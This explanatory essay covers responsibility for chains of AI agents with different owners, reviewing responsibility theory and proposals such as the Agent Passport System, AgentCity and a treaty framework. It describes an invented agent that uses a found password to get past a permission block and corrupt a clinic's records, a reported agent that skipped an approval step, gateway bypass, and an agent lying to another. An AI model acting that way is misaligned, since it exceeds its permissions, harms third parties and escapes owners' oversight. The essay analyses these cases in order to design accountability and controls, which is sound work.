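# The Agent Social Contract: Who Is Responsible for AI Agents with Different Creators and Owners

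## The parties behind an AI agent and what has to be settled among them

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions over several steps to reach a goal someone else has set. A chatbot produces text for a reader to act on, while an agent can search the web, edit a database, send an email or buy something itself, because its builders have connected the model to tools. These tools are mostly ordinary programs that carry out the steps the model selects. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and manage calendars, and some agents pass parts of their work to other agents.

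Any one agent involves several people and companies, who often don't know each other. One company trains the model, another builds a product with it, a shop or hospital runs the product, and an employee types the instruction. If the agent hires another agent with a different owner, a second group becomes involved, and perhaps nobody planned for the two groups to deal with each other. An *agent social contract* is a shared set of rules that would bind all of them, covering which agent belongs to whom, what each may do, who is responsible for damage and who keeps the earnings. The phrase comes from social contract theory, which bases a government's authority on an agreement among the people it governs.

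### Who the parties are

Between March and May 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than 20 members of the country's legal community, including staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta, to discuss who should pay when agents cause harm. IMDA's resulting paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), sorts the people around an agent into seven categories. The right-hand column gives simpler terms for them.

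| Category | What it does | Simpler term |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model that does the planning | Creator |
| Tooling provider | Supplies tools the agent calls, such as a browser controller | Supplier |
| Platform provider | Offers a platform on which others build agents | Supplier |
| System provider | Builds the agent, choosing its tools, standing instructions and safeguards | Creator |
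| Deployer | Uses the agent in its own business and sets its permissions | Operator, usually also owner |
| End user | Gives the agent tasks | End user |
| Third party | Feels the effects of what the agent does | Third party |

These are archetypes, and one company can fill several of them. A firm that trains a model and also sells a personal assistant built on it is both model developer and system provider. The list has no entry for the owner, the person or organisation for whose account the agent runs and who may change or stop it. In most businesses the deployer is the owner, but the two differ when a contractor configures and runs agents for a client, an arrangement that appears in the longer list in IMDA's annex. Private customers are also hard to classify. Someone who buys a personal assistant and tells it what it may access is its end user and owner, and closely resembles its operator.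 IMDA's group briefly considered treating such a person as a deployer but mostly preferred not to.

The European Union's AI Act largely leaves out tool makers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's abilities and risks depend on its tools, which often come from companies that the Act counts neither as providers of general-purpose models nor as providers of AI systems.

The parties have uneven control over an agent. A model developer can shape how the agent behaves in general but seldom sees what a particular shop does with it. The shop knows what it uses the agent for but can change very little about the model. Much of the disagreement about responsibility is about which of these kinds of control should make a party responsible.

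### Responsibility, authority and benefit

Authority is the right to decide what an agent may do and the permission the agent gets as a result. Benefit covers what the agent's work earns or saves and who is entitled to it. Responsibility means having to answer for what the agent does, and the word has several senses.

A Cambridge handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), distinguishes causing harm, being to blame for it, and having a duty to prevent it, using the example of a scientist who works with a tube of poison. If a fly gets into her eye and she drops the tube, she has caused the deaths that follow, but nobody would condemn her. If she drops it on purpose, she is to blame. Whether or not she drops it, her job obliges her to check the tubes for cracks and keep the room sealed. She has this duty before anything goes wrong, while blame comes afterwards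 and makes a person a fair target for reproach or punishment.

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, often follows blame but does not have to. Under strict liability, a person must pay without any proof of carelessness, as manufacturers of defective products do in many countries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's worry that once a court has found someone to compensate the victim, nobody else has to answer for the harm. Accountability in her sense applies to everyone who had a part in the outcome.

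### An invented case

Ana owns a shop and runs an assistant agent there. Firm B built the agent on a model from firm A. Eli, who works for Ana, asks the agent to clean up the customer records for no more than £500. The agent hires a second agent, which belongs to Ben, for £200. (Here, "hires" means that one program sends another a job and a payment.) Ben's agent hires a third, which belongs to firm C, for £80. Partway through, a permission check blocks C's agent. It uses a password it has found and corrupts the records of a clinic that Dana runs, which costs her £30,000. The job still gets done, and it earns Ana £1,000.

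This example is invented, but the behaviour it describes is plausible. IMDA's group heard of a real agent that had fixed a bug in a company's code and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval step and deployed the fix.

In the terms above, firm A is the model developer and firm B the system provider, so both are creators. Ana is the operator and owner of the first agent, and Eli is its end user. Ben and firm C each own and operate another agent. Dana is a third party because she has no agreement with any of them. Ana has probably never heard of firm C.

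Ana keeps £800 after paying for Ben's agent, Ben keeps £120 after paying for C's, and firm C gets £80, all before their other costs. Together they gain £1,000, and Dana has lost thirty times as much. The first agent stayed within the only limit Eli gave it, spending £200 of the £500 allowed, but that limit did not restrict how much damage could be done.

Who is responsible for Dana's £30,000? *Agents of Chaos (2026)*, a report on experiments with agents, ends with much the same question and leaves open whether the owner, the user who triggered the agent or the organisation that deployed it should be responsible. The question is hard for two reasons, which people often treat as one.

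### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the older difficulty, which does not depend on computers, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result, and he called this the problem of many hands. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame everyone together, and Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. In the clinic case, the first would put all the blame on Ana, who started the chain without knowing how long it would get, and the second would blame Eli as much as firm C.

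Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) describes the four levels at which she found it. Companies produce software without any one person being responsible for all the decisions. Different teams write different parts and borrow others from outside. The finished programs depend on other programs, and they run on hardware that can also fail. The standard case is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, three of whom died. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, inflated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of earlier accidents. Any one of these might have been harmless without the rest, and the investigators concluded that it was hard to blame a single person.

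Agents make responsibility harder to trace. In a company, the chain of command at least shows who was in charge. When one agent directs another, according to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), the directing agent has nominal authority but sees little of how the other reaches its results, while the agent doing the work has practical control but lacks the wider context. Ana's agent could not have told her about the password. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that what an agent does depends on its builder's standing instructions, the user's request, the text the model itself generates, and whatever tools and other agents return. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that in a system of many agents, a chain of responsibility may have no single endpoint.

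That is probably too pessimistic for a chain as short as Dana's. Cooper and colleagues think people can solve the technical problem of tracing harm through layers of borrowed components, and Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, recommends asking a narrower question. Nobody may be responsible for "the loss at the clinic" as a whole, but somebody at firm C either decided that its agent could try any password it found or never considered the matter. Thompson considers ignorance of the particular act a weak excuse if the pattern of failure is common enough that a competent person would have guarded against it.

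Thompson concedes that even after everyone has received their fair share of blame, the harm can be greater than all their faults combined. He proposes appointing specific people in advance to oversee the organisation's design, so that someone can be held responsible next time. He admits the irony of adding people to solve a problem caused by having too many involved.

Without some such arrangement, blame tends to fall on the nearest human. Here that would be Eli, who typed one sentence. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

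### The responsibility gap

In the problem of many hands, responsible people exist, but it is hard to work out who did what. The second difficulty is that there may be nobody who is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines create this situation.

Matthias starts from the premise that responsibility requires control. It is fair to hold a person responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. For ordinary machines, this makes responsibility easy to assign, because the manufacturer transfers control to the operator by describing in the manual what the machine will do. His example is a candle. If the owner uses it normally and burns her house down, she is responsible. If it explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

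The rule fails for a learning machine because the machine has no complete manual. Its behaviour comes from training and from what happens to it in use, and no one can work out that behaviour from a neural network's internal numbers. Some systems learn by trial and error while they work, so their makers must allow them to make mistakes. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor, so that she misses an important meeting. The operator did nothing wrong, and the manufacturer used a sound algorithm and could not have predicted this particular wait. Having a human check every decision would not help, since people use such machines where no expert is available or where events move too fast. Blaming the operator or the manufacturer would be unjust, so society must either give up these machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic,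 or accept harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

This argument partly applies to Ana's agent. The step about learning on the job is weaker than it was for the lift, because language models usually do not rewrite themselves between jobs. But nobody can predict an agent's next action from the model, and the agent works in surroundings its makers never saw. The argument rests mostly on these two points.

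Most critics reply that somebody chose to put the machine to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of this argument by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who compare the case to a drunk driver. The driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he decided to drink. Some members of IMDA's group similarly argued that everyone now knows agents do unexpected things, so whoever builds or uses one has foreseen that risk and accepted it. Builders and users also choose how much freedom to give an agent.

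Matthias anticipates this and grants in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without proper warnings, though he adds that there may have been no safer lift to sell. That defence works better for a Mars rover than for a shop's customer records, which Ana could have paid a person to tidy. The comparison with the driver is also weak, because buying an ordinary office product isn't already wrong in the way that drinking before driving is. Knowing only that "something" might go wrong is also very vague, and IMDA's group doubted that a court would consider it enough unless someone first defined the type of harm.

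If the reply succeeds anyway, the responsibility gap closes, because firm A chose to release its model, firm B chose to build on it, Ana chose to run the agent, and Ben and firm C chose to offer their agents for hire. Dana then faces the problem of many hands again, since responsibility has to be divided among all of these parties.

The apparent size of the gap also depends on which kind of responsibility is missing. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but a law could make firm C pay Dana even if nobody there deserves blame. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, denies that there is a gap in blame but finds one in what philosophers call active responsibility, where the people who should be preventing harm lack the awareness, ability or motivation to do it. That gap may matter most for Dana, because it is the only one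 somebody could have closed before she lost anything.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves, in a formal model of people and agents acting together, that beyond a computable threshold of agent autonomy no accountability scheme can meet a certain set of conditions. One of these conditions is that responsibility for every type of outcome be fully allocated. One way to avoid this result is to drop that condition and leave some losses unassigned, but this does not help the people who bear them. Another is to keep agents below the threshold.

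### The answers on offer

The Agent Social Contract, a proposal published in 2026, would give agents signed identities, narrow their authority each time they delegate, and name the people who benefit from their work. Other proposals would place agents with different owners under common constitutions or treaties. A simpler view holds that whoever runs an agent is responsible for it. The main alternative holds the companies that created the agent responsible, because they shaped what it does. A third view would divide responsibility among suppliers and users according to what each could control. Some would also hold the agent itself responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends ways to hold either the AI or an entity linked to it accountable, partly because an owner can die or hide behind shell companies while the agent keeps running.

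## The Agent Social Contract: signed identity, narrowing authority and named beneficiaries

Tymofii Pidlisnyi's *The Agent Social Contract* (2026) is about agents that manage money, make agreements and work across company boundaries without any standard way to show who they are or whom they work for. He treats this as three connected problems: how agents prove their identity, how they decide what to do, and how the value they create reaches people. In his first draft of *Agent Passport System (APS)*, from March 2026, he writes that MCP, which connects agents to tools, has no built-in identity check, and that A2A, which connects agents to each other, lets them declare their own identities. When one agent passes work to another and the second calls a tool, the record of who authorised the work is lost.

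Pidlisnyi's answer is software in four layers. The first gives each agent a cryptographic identity. The second is a ranked list of values, which he sums up as loyalty, openness, kindness and accountability. The list borrows from constitutional AI, a method of training models on written principles. The third layer is a reputation that an agent can carry between platforms, and the fourth distributes value to human beneficiaries. The first version had 3,154 lines of code and 65 automated tests, including 23 attack scenarios.

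The idea of a social contract for agents is slightly older than Pidlisnyi's version. Chaffer (2025), in *Incentivized Symbiosis*, summarises a framework he wrote with Justin Goldston and Gemach D.A.T.A.I., in which humans and AI agents are the two parties to the contract. People would get better decisions and payments in digital tokens, while training would reward agents for behaviour that fits human goals. A blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, would record their dealings. Chaffer offers this as a research agenda and doesn't propose a technical mechanism. Pidlisnyi proposes a mechanism that doesn't use a blockchain, and he wants every record to lead back to a human.

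### Passports and principals

The system relies on digital signatures. A program generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives out. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed a message and that nobody has changed the message since.

Draft 04 of *Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026), dated 28 September, sets out the current rules. An agent's passport is a short file with its public key, an identifier, issue and expiry times, and the abilities the agent claims to have. The agent signs the file itself, so it is weaker than a passport from a government that has checked who the holder is. The signature shows only that whoever made the file had the private key, so it would be valid even if Firm C's agent falsely listed "careful data cleaning" among its abilities.

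The passport doesn't name an owner either. The March version did, but Pidlisnyi has since moved this information to a separate record called a principal binding. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, usually its owner. Ana would sign the binding with her own key and could limit it to particular audiences and kinds of authority. Someone who checks it then reports one of three levels of confidence:

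- If only the agent claims to work for Ana, the claim is self-asserted.
- If Ana's key signed the binding, the claim is principal-attested.
- If the checker has also confirmed who the principal is, the principal is externally verified.

Dana needs the last level because without it she might learn that the holder of some key is responsible for an agent and still not know whom to write to.

These records leave out the companies that created the agent. The project's early tools had optional fields for an agent's platform and models, as skills.sh's *Agent Passport System* documents, but the September passport's fixed set of fields includes neither. Firms A and B would appear in the chain only if they were also someone's principal.

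### Authority that only narrows

A delegation is a signed statement that passes some authority to another party. Ana signs one for her agent, her agent signs one for Ben's agent, and Ben's agent signs one for C's. Each delegation must cover seven dimensions, and it may not be wider than the delegation above it in any of them. The table shows the rules and how they might apply to Ana's chain. The spending limits match the running example, and the other entries are illustrations.

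| Dimension | Rule for the next delegation | Ana's agent | Ben's agent | C's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every permission must fall under one above | All work on the shop's customer records | Editing those records | Editing addresses |
| Spend | Same unit, no higher limit | £500 | £200 | £80 |
| Depth | At least one fewer handover left | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Time | Must fall within the period above | Monday to Friday | Monday to Wednesday | Tuesday |
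| Reputation | Ceiling, from 0 to 100, may not rise | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Values | Must keep every required principle and may add more | Traceability | Traceability, auditability | Traceability, auditability |
| Reversibility | May not move towards irreversible actions | Compensable | Compensable | Compensable |

Reversibility has three levels: tentative, compensable and irreversible. If the system can't classify an action, it treats the action as irreversible, so none of these three agents could take it.

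*Faceted Authority Attenuation* (2026), a companion paper, states the rule mathematically. An agent's authority is a list of seven values, a = (a₁, …, a₇), and a ≤ b only if aₖ ≤ bₖ for every k from 1 to 7. A delegation is valid only if the new authority is ≤ the old one. The relation is transitive, so if C's authority is ≤ Ben's and Ben's is ≤ that of Ana's agent, C's is also ≤ that of Ana's agent. The same holds for a chain of any length. A party can't trade one dimension for another, so a delegation with a lower spending limit but a wider scope is invalid.

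Each spending limit also covers spending by every agent below it in the tree of delegations. Suppose Ben's agent, which has a limit of £200, hires three agents and gives each a limit of £80. Each delegation is valid, since £80 is less than £200. But if the first two agents spend their full £80, the system refuses the third agent's £80 payment because it would bring the total to £240. Before any payment, the system reserves the amount against every limit further up the chain at once, and if one reservation fails, it makes none of them.

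This needs a single ledger that is always up to date, because the signatures fix the limits but don't record how much the agents have spent. One company can keep it in an ordinary database, but Ana, Ben and firm C would have to share a ledger or trust someone to keep it for them.

The depth rule gives Ana a simple way to keep strangers from using her authority. If she gives her agent a depth of 1, Ben's agent gets 0 and can't pass her authority on to C's. But Ben could still copy her records to his own server and hire firm C under a delegation that starts with him. Ana's limits wouldn't apply to that delegation, because they only cover authority that comes from her.

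The rules are least developed where an action needs permission from two owners. Pidlisnyi doesn't let an agent combine two chains of authority to justify one action, which stops it from adding up budgets that nobody meant it to combine. But Ben's agent might have Ana's permission to edit her records and Ben's permission to use a paid service, and need both for the same step. Draft 04 leaves such cases to a supplementary specification, called a "profile", that nobody has written. This is a large omission for a system meant to connect agents with different owners.

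### Values and reputation

Later versions of the software have a list of seven principles, the Human Values Floor. The software enforces five mandatory principles: traceability, honest identity, scoped authority, revocability and auditability. The other two, non-deception and proportionality, are only "strong considerations" and work through the agent's reputation. The enforced principles mostly require an agent to use the passport system properly. Non-deception and proportionality are closer to ordinary ethics and are the hardest for a program to check.

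An owner accepts the list by running the command that creates the passport, though it's debatable how much consent this shows. Further down the chain, the values rule prevents any delegation from dropping a required principle. Pidlisnyi points out that this doesn't show that the agent complies with the required principles.

For reputation, the system uses the lower of the agent's current score and the ceiling in its delegation. aeoess' *Agent Passport System*, the project's code page, describes five tiers of trust that agents earn separately for each type of work. A long record of tidying addresses would not give an agent easier access to payments. If a check depends on a score that is missing or outdated, the result is indeterminate, and the system may not count it as valid.

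### Taking authority back

The party that issued a delegation can revoke it at any time but can't undo the revocation. Ana can't revoke C's delegation directly because she didn't issue it, but she can revoke the delegation to her own agent. That invalidates every chain that runs through it, including Ben's, C's and those of any agents further down that she doesn't know about. Dana issued no delegations, so she has none to revoke, even while C's agent is damaging her records.

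A revocation takes effect for each checker when it reaches that checker. The system therefore checks again just before it sends an action, and if it can't determine whether a delegation is still in force, it can't treat the chain as valid. Revocation doesn't undo finished actions. Pidlisnyi gives no general rule for half-finished jobs, because whether to stop, restart, continue under new authority or undo the work depends on the job.

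### Signed records of each action

Between the agent and the systems it works on sits a gateway, a program that checks each request and passes on only those it has approved. Suppose C's agent wants to correct an address in Ana's customer list. It first signs an intent, which names the operation, the target system and a hash of the exact data. (A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing the file even slightly gives a different hash.)

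The gateway checks the chain, the limits and any revocations, then signs a decision to permit the action, deny it or permit a narrower version. A permit works once, for that action only, and expires, after five seconds in Pidlisnyi's sample record. If C's agent gets a permit to correct one address and then sends a request to delete the whole list, the hashes don't match and the gateway rejects the request. If they match, the gateway checks again that the authority is still good, sends the request on and signs a result of "succeeded", "failed" or "unknown". The decision includes the intent's identifier and the result includes the decision's, so a later reader can link the three.

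"Unknown" covers cases such as a lost connection, where the gateway can't tell whether the action happened. The agent then needs a new decision before it retries, since the first attempt may have succeeded.

An agent that works all day produces many of these records, and its owner may want to prove that one of them is genuine without handing over the rest. The project uses a Merkle tree for this. With four records, it works as follows:

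1. The software hashes each record, which gives h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
2. It hashes h₁ and h₂ together to get h₁₂, and h₃ and h₄ together to get h₃₄.
3. It hashes h₁₂ and h₃₄ together to get a single hash, the root, which the owner gives out.
4. To prove that record 3 is in the set, the owner shows record 3, h₄ and h₁₂. The checker computes h₃ from the record, then h₃₄, then the root, and compares the result with the root that the owner gave out.

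A proof for one of four records needs two extra hashes, and each doubling of the number of records adds one more. Sixteen hashes are enough for 2¹⁶ = 65,536 records and 17 for 2¹⁷ = 131,072, which is why skills.sh gives about 17 for 100,000 records. At 32 bytes per hash, a 17-hash proof takes 544 bytes. It shows that the record is in the set behind the root, but the owner could still have written a false record or left an embarrassing one out of the tree.

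### The clinic case under these rules

If all the agents used the system and every action went through a gateway, C's agent could have corrected addresses in Ana's list on Tuesday, but it could not have hired a fourth agent, spent £81 or touched the clinic, because its scope covered only Ana's records. Nobody in the chain could have widened that scope to include the clinic, which belongs to Dana. If the clinic also used the system, it would decide for itself whose delegations to accept, and it would have no reason to accept a chain that starts with Ana.

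But C's agent found a password and logged in to the clinic directly. The clinic's computer accepts anyone who has the password, so the gateway never received a request. The signed records would all be in order, with valid passports, valid delegations, spending of no more than £80 and a list of corrected addresses, but none would include Dana's £30,000 loss.

Pidlisnyi calls this "ambient bypass" and does not claim to prevent it. The system assumes that every important action passes through the gateway, and he warns that the records can't confirm this, so the lack of a recorded bypass doesn't show that none occurred. He was more confident in the March draft, where he argued that an agent cannot get around the gateway because the gateway holds the login details for the target systems. That is true of logins the agent never sees, but an agent could still use a password that someone has left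 in a file.

Firm C could close this hole by running its agent on a machine that can reach the outside world only through the gateway, but Ana can't tell from the records whether it did. Draft 04 also doesn't specify who runs the gateway. If firm C does, the company with the most to lose from Dana's complaint would produce the main evidence about it.

The system would also miss some harm that does go through the gateway. If C's agent had scrambled the addresses in Ana's own list, the gateway might have permitted each edit, since it checks whether the agent has permission to edit, not whether the new addresses are correct. The reversibility rule would help if someone had classified the edits as irreversible, but Ana may well have a backup, which would make them compensable.

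These records would still help Dana. If the clinic's logs pointed to firm C's agent, she could follow the signed delegations from that agent to Ben's and then to Ana's. This would make Thompson's problem of many hands easier, because she could see which agents were involved. But the chain may not give her a name, because Draft 04 has no record that links a principal to the particular authority an agent used. Pidlisnyi lists this as an open question. He also states that a chain of authority doesn't imply any allocation of liability or compensation, so Dana would still need some other rule to decide who owes her £30,000.

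Records that let Dana trace the chain can also compromise Ana's privacy by showing outsiders whom she deals with and when. Pidlisnyi recommends that people disclose only what a checker needs and use different identifiers in different settings, but using different identifiers makes agents harder to trace.

### What became of the beneficiaries

In the early software, the command that creates a passport also takes the name of a beneficiary, and another command produces Merkle proofs of the work done for that beneficiary. Ana's agent would name Ana, Ben's would name Ben, and C's would name firm C or someone at it. Naming beneficiaries doesn't itself pay them, and whether they should be paid is a separate question.

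Pidlisnyi now separates four questions about an agent's work: whose authority permitted it; what data, models and tools contributed to it; on whose behalf the agent acted; and who receives the value. Draft 04 covers the first in full and the third in part, and leaves contributions and beneficiaries to companion specifications. The draft therefore provides a way to record the £200 limit on Ben's agent, but not how Ana, Ben and firm C divided the £1,000.

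He has a good reason to separate the beneficiary from the principal. A consulting firm may authorise an agent to write a report that benefits the firm's client, and a single "owner" field couldn't record both parties. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *First-Class Identity for Digital Actors* draws similar distinctions for a purchasing agent. The company controls the agent, a department may operate it, and the beneficiary may be the company, one department or a client.

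The September draft is more cautious than the March one in other ways. The first of the system's eight guarantees was "identity unforgeability" in March and is now "identity verifiability". Pidlisnyi says that a valid signature shows who attested to a record but doesn't prove that the event took place. A result marked "succeeded" records what the gateway observed, so evidence that a payment arrived or a file changed has to come from another source, such as the bank or the clinic's own logs. If an attacker takes over an agent that still has its private key, the agent can sign false statements about itself with valid signatures. Pidlisnyi accepts that his rules don't solve this.

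### Standing, code and outside use

Pidlisnyi published the first software package on 22 February 2026 and the first Internet-Draft in late March. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Draft 04 is an individual submission with no working group behind it, and the IETF had none for agent identity or authorisation when he wrote it. The draft expires on 1 April 2027 unless he replaces it.

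The project has grown quickly, from 65 tests in the original paper to 1,634 by late March and 4,026 by July, when the tests ran 97% of the lines of code. The July figures come from OpenSSF's *agent-passport-system*, the project's self-assessment for a foundation that promotes secure open-source software. The same page lists a single maintainer, which is a weakness for a system that unrelated companies would have to depend on.

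Pidlisnyi reports that 49 of the 99 requirements in draft 04 are not yet in either his TypeScript or his Python package. Neither package stops an agent from using a permit twice or includes the ledger for shared spending limits. Both tasks belong to the gateway, a separate program. A developer who installed only the packages could check that each £80 delegation fits under Ben's £200 limit, but would have to build or obtain something else to catch the third £80 payment.

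There is little evidence that anyone besides Pidlisnyi uses the system. In the March draft, he mentioned validation by "a five-member working group on production infrastructure" without naming the members. In September, he wrote that his test results come from software he maintains and don't establish independent implementation or adoption. The code page credits an outside contributor with the idea for one feature, a setting for when to recheck a credential. According to the project's listing in a directory of agent tools, *Agent Passport System*, it has one independent citation, in a preprint by Nanook and Gerundium.

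## Constitutions and treaties for agents with different owners

Pidlisnyi's system records who authorised an action, but it has no body that makes rules for everyone, hears complaints or imposes penalties. Three designs from 2026 add such institutions. Two give agents something like a government, with lawmakers and judges. The third uses treaties between separate owners.

### What goes wrong without shared rules

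Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, gave agents with no common rules the easy office job of arranging 30-minute meetings between a professor and up to seven students or teaching assistants. Each agent could see only its own person's calendar. In one set-up every agent ran on GPT-5.4. In the other, one agent, usually the professor's, ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

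Even honest agents often failed. With three or more assistants, the mixed set-up never booked a group meeting in ten attempts when the professor's agent kept a separate conversation with each person. Some assistants ended up with different times, and some groups kept sending messages without agreeing. With GPT-5.4, arranging a meeting between one student and the professor took 162 messages on average, largely because the agents kept thanking each other.

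Some of these problems have a simple fix. When the professor's agent kept all its conversations in one memory, the mixed set-up's success rate with seven assistants rose from 0% to 90%, with no need for a shared institution. Dishonest agents are harder to handle. In one test, an agent falsely told another that an appointment had been cancelled, and the lie worked every time when both agents used GPT-5.4. Chugh and colleagues therefore propose five layers of shared software, with identity checks at the bottom and enforcement at the top. Their tests support common rules about who may speak when and whose word counts, but the enforcement layer is only a proposal.

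### Planner, worker and judge in one

Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, argues that many agent failures occur because the same agent usually plans a job, does it and decides whether the result is good enough. Ruan calls this a "logic monopoly" and compares it to a state whose parliament, government and courts are one body. Developers often give agents separate roles, such as planner and reviewer, but only through written instructions, which an agent can ignore. Ana's chain fits this description because C's agent decided to get around the block, chose to use the password to do it and carried on with the job, and nobody else checked any of these decisions.

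Ruan proposes separating the three powers. In the legislation branch, agents negotiate how to divide a job into tasks and record the result in smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that enforce their terms automatically. In the execution branch, software and worker agents carry out the tasks, and the agents that planned them take no part. In the adjudication branch, people check the results and can stop the job. The contract for Ana's job would list the tasks, the services each task may use, the budget and the penalty for each kind of failure.

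Like Pidlisnyi's gateway, such a contract can't by itself stop an agent that logs in to the clinic directly. Ruan also wants agents to work inside sealed areas of a processor that can prove which code is running. This would help if the agents had no other connection to the internet.

His case for a blockchain depends on how much the parties trust each other. He accepts that an ordinary database would do within one company. A few firms that know each other could share a database if they all trusted whoever ran it. He thinks only a public blockchain will work for thousands of anonymous strangers, because no single party controls the record. Ana, Ben and firm C are somewhere in between. Ana has never heard of firm C, but it has a name and an address, and a court could reach it.

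Ruan also considers whether firms could make contracts in pairs. He objects that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of firms, so 10 firms have 45 pairs and 100 firms have 4,950. This overstates the work, since each firm needs contracts only with the firms it deals with. His better objection is that no pair of firms can see what the whole network is doing.

The rules are enforced through deposits. When Ben accepts work from Ana, he locks digital tokens in a fund on Ana's side, and firm C does the same for Ben. If Ana's judges find that firm C's agent broke the rules, Ana's fund takes Ben's deposit and Ben takes firm C's. Ben pays first even though his agent only hired another, so he has a reason to care which agents it hires.

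Disputes between firms can go up to a body that Ruan calls the "Supreme Court" of the agent economy. It can confiscate deposits, cancel an agent's identity and ban its owner's business from the network. Each member's voting power depends on their reputation and how many tokens they have locked up. Programs impose routine penalties in milliseconds, but people take hours or days to decide new kinds of cases.

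Nobody has shown that this design works in practice. Ruan's main example, a settlement of payments between countries, is a walk-through, not a deployment. He also works for the NetX Foundation, which promotes NETX, the token the system runs on. His employer would benefit if people accepted his conclusion that agents need this kind of blockchain.

### AgentCity

In *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), people write a top layer of contracts that sets the system's purpose and limits, and a middle layer that covers procedure. Agents can't change either layer and write only the contracts for particular jobs. At least five agents must sponsor a proposal, 60% must vote, and each voter ranks all the options. The option that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons wins, and software checks it against the top layer before it takes effect.

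Each agent has one vote, so an owner could register many agents to win. A deposit for each registration is meant to make this expensive, but the prototype requires only about $2.50 per agent.

Every agent has a registered human owner, who also owns any agent or tool that it creates. The system may penalize the owner by taking part of a deposit or freezing the agent. Firm C would therefore pay for what its agent did, and Ben would not have to pay first. Ruan and Zhang's central claim is that individual accountability is enough. They expect the whole group to behave acceptably without anyone controlling all of it, provided that owners keep their own agents in line and most owners are reasonable. A reasonable majority may be enough to keep a market running, but it may not prevent harm from a single agent, like the one that corrupted Dana's records.

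A deposit deters cheating only if the cheater expects to lose more than they gain:

P × s × f > g

Here P is the chance of detection, s is the deposit, f is the share of it that the owner forfeits, and g is the gain from cheating. Ruan and Zhang set f at 0.33. To estimate P, they imagine three agents doing the same task, with the majority deciding which result to accept. They assume that each of the three has a 12% chance of colluding with the cheater, and that each honest one has a 50% chance of noticing a problem.

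| Dishonest agents among the three | Probability | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.681 | 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.279 | 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.040 | 0, because they outvote the rest |

So P = 0.681 × 0.875 + 0.279 × 0.75 ≈ 0.805, and the deposit must be at least 1 ÷ (0.805 × 0.33) ≈ 3.76 times the possible gain. If a cheater could capture the whole value of a $100,000 job, the deposit would need to be at least about $376,000.

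Honest owners get their deposits back, so they lose only the interest, about $52 for one day at 5% a year. But they need $376,000 up front, which Ruan and Zhang admit could leave the riskiest work to wealthy operators. The smallest deposit in their prototype is worth 38 cents and deters cheating only when the gain is about 10 cents or less. They present that deposit as an illustration, and the 12% and 50% are also assumptions.

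The experiments were still running when Ruan and Zhang published, and they had completed only a pilot with five agents and mock contracts. The main experiment has 200 agents that share a limited pool of resources and try to complete ten projects of 25 tasks each over 200 rounds. The researchers make 60% of the agents cooperative, 25% self-interested and 15% hostile. They compare four versions:

- no rules
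- rules that exist only in the agents' instructions
- smart contracts
- smart contracts with payments, penalties and judges

They run each version ten times, for 40 runs in total. At round 100 they add 15 more hostile agents, remove 20 agents with good reputations and declare one finished project a failure. They predict that the full system will complete at least eight of the ten projects and that the version without rules will complete fewer than four. A second experiment varies the number of agents from 50 to 1,000.

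Ten runs per version can detect only very large differences. Software with fixed decision rules also replaces the human judges. Even if the predictions come true, the experiment won't show whether a real firm C would repair its agent after losing a deposit, which the central claim depends on.

### Treaties between people

*The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) treats one person, a permanent record of their work and all the agents working from that record as a single unit, a "civilization", because agents are short-lived. When a laptop goes to sleep, its agents stop, but their owner and the record remain. Messages from other people's agents go into the record even when none of the owner's agents is running. Both sides record what they have agreed, and important changes need both signatures.

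When several people work on a project, each assigns it a lead agent, called the "governor". They keep a shared description of the project, which acts as a treaty that binds only the governors. If Ana and Ben made a treaty about her customer records, Ben's other agents could handle his shopping or private letters without following it. Ana would have no say over the rest of Ben's life, but she would also have no treaty with firm C unless the firm joined the project with its own governor.

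Every chain of responsibility in the framework ends at a human or, where an organisation takes the person's place, as with firm C, at the organisation as a legal person. Liu calls the human the "creator", meaning the person the agents work for, so the word corresponds to the owner and not to firms A and B, which made Ana's agent. Liu proposes no new liability rules, and the records are meant to help people apply the existing ones. They show whether someone announced a change, whether the notice was clear, whether the other side checked it and whether the work was done correctly.

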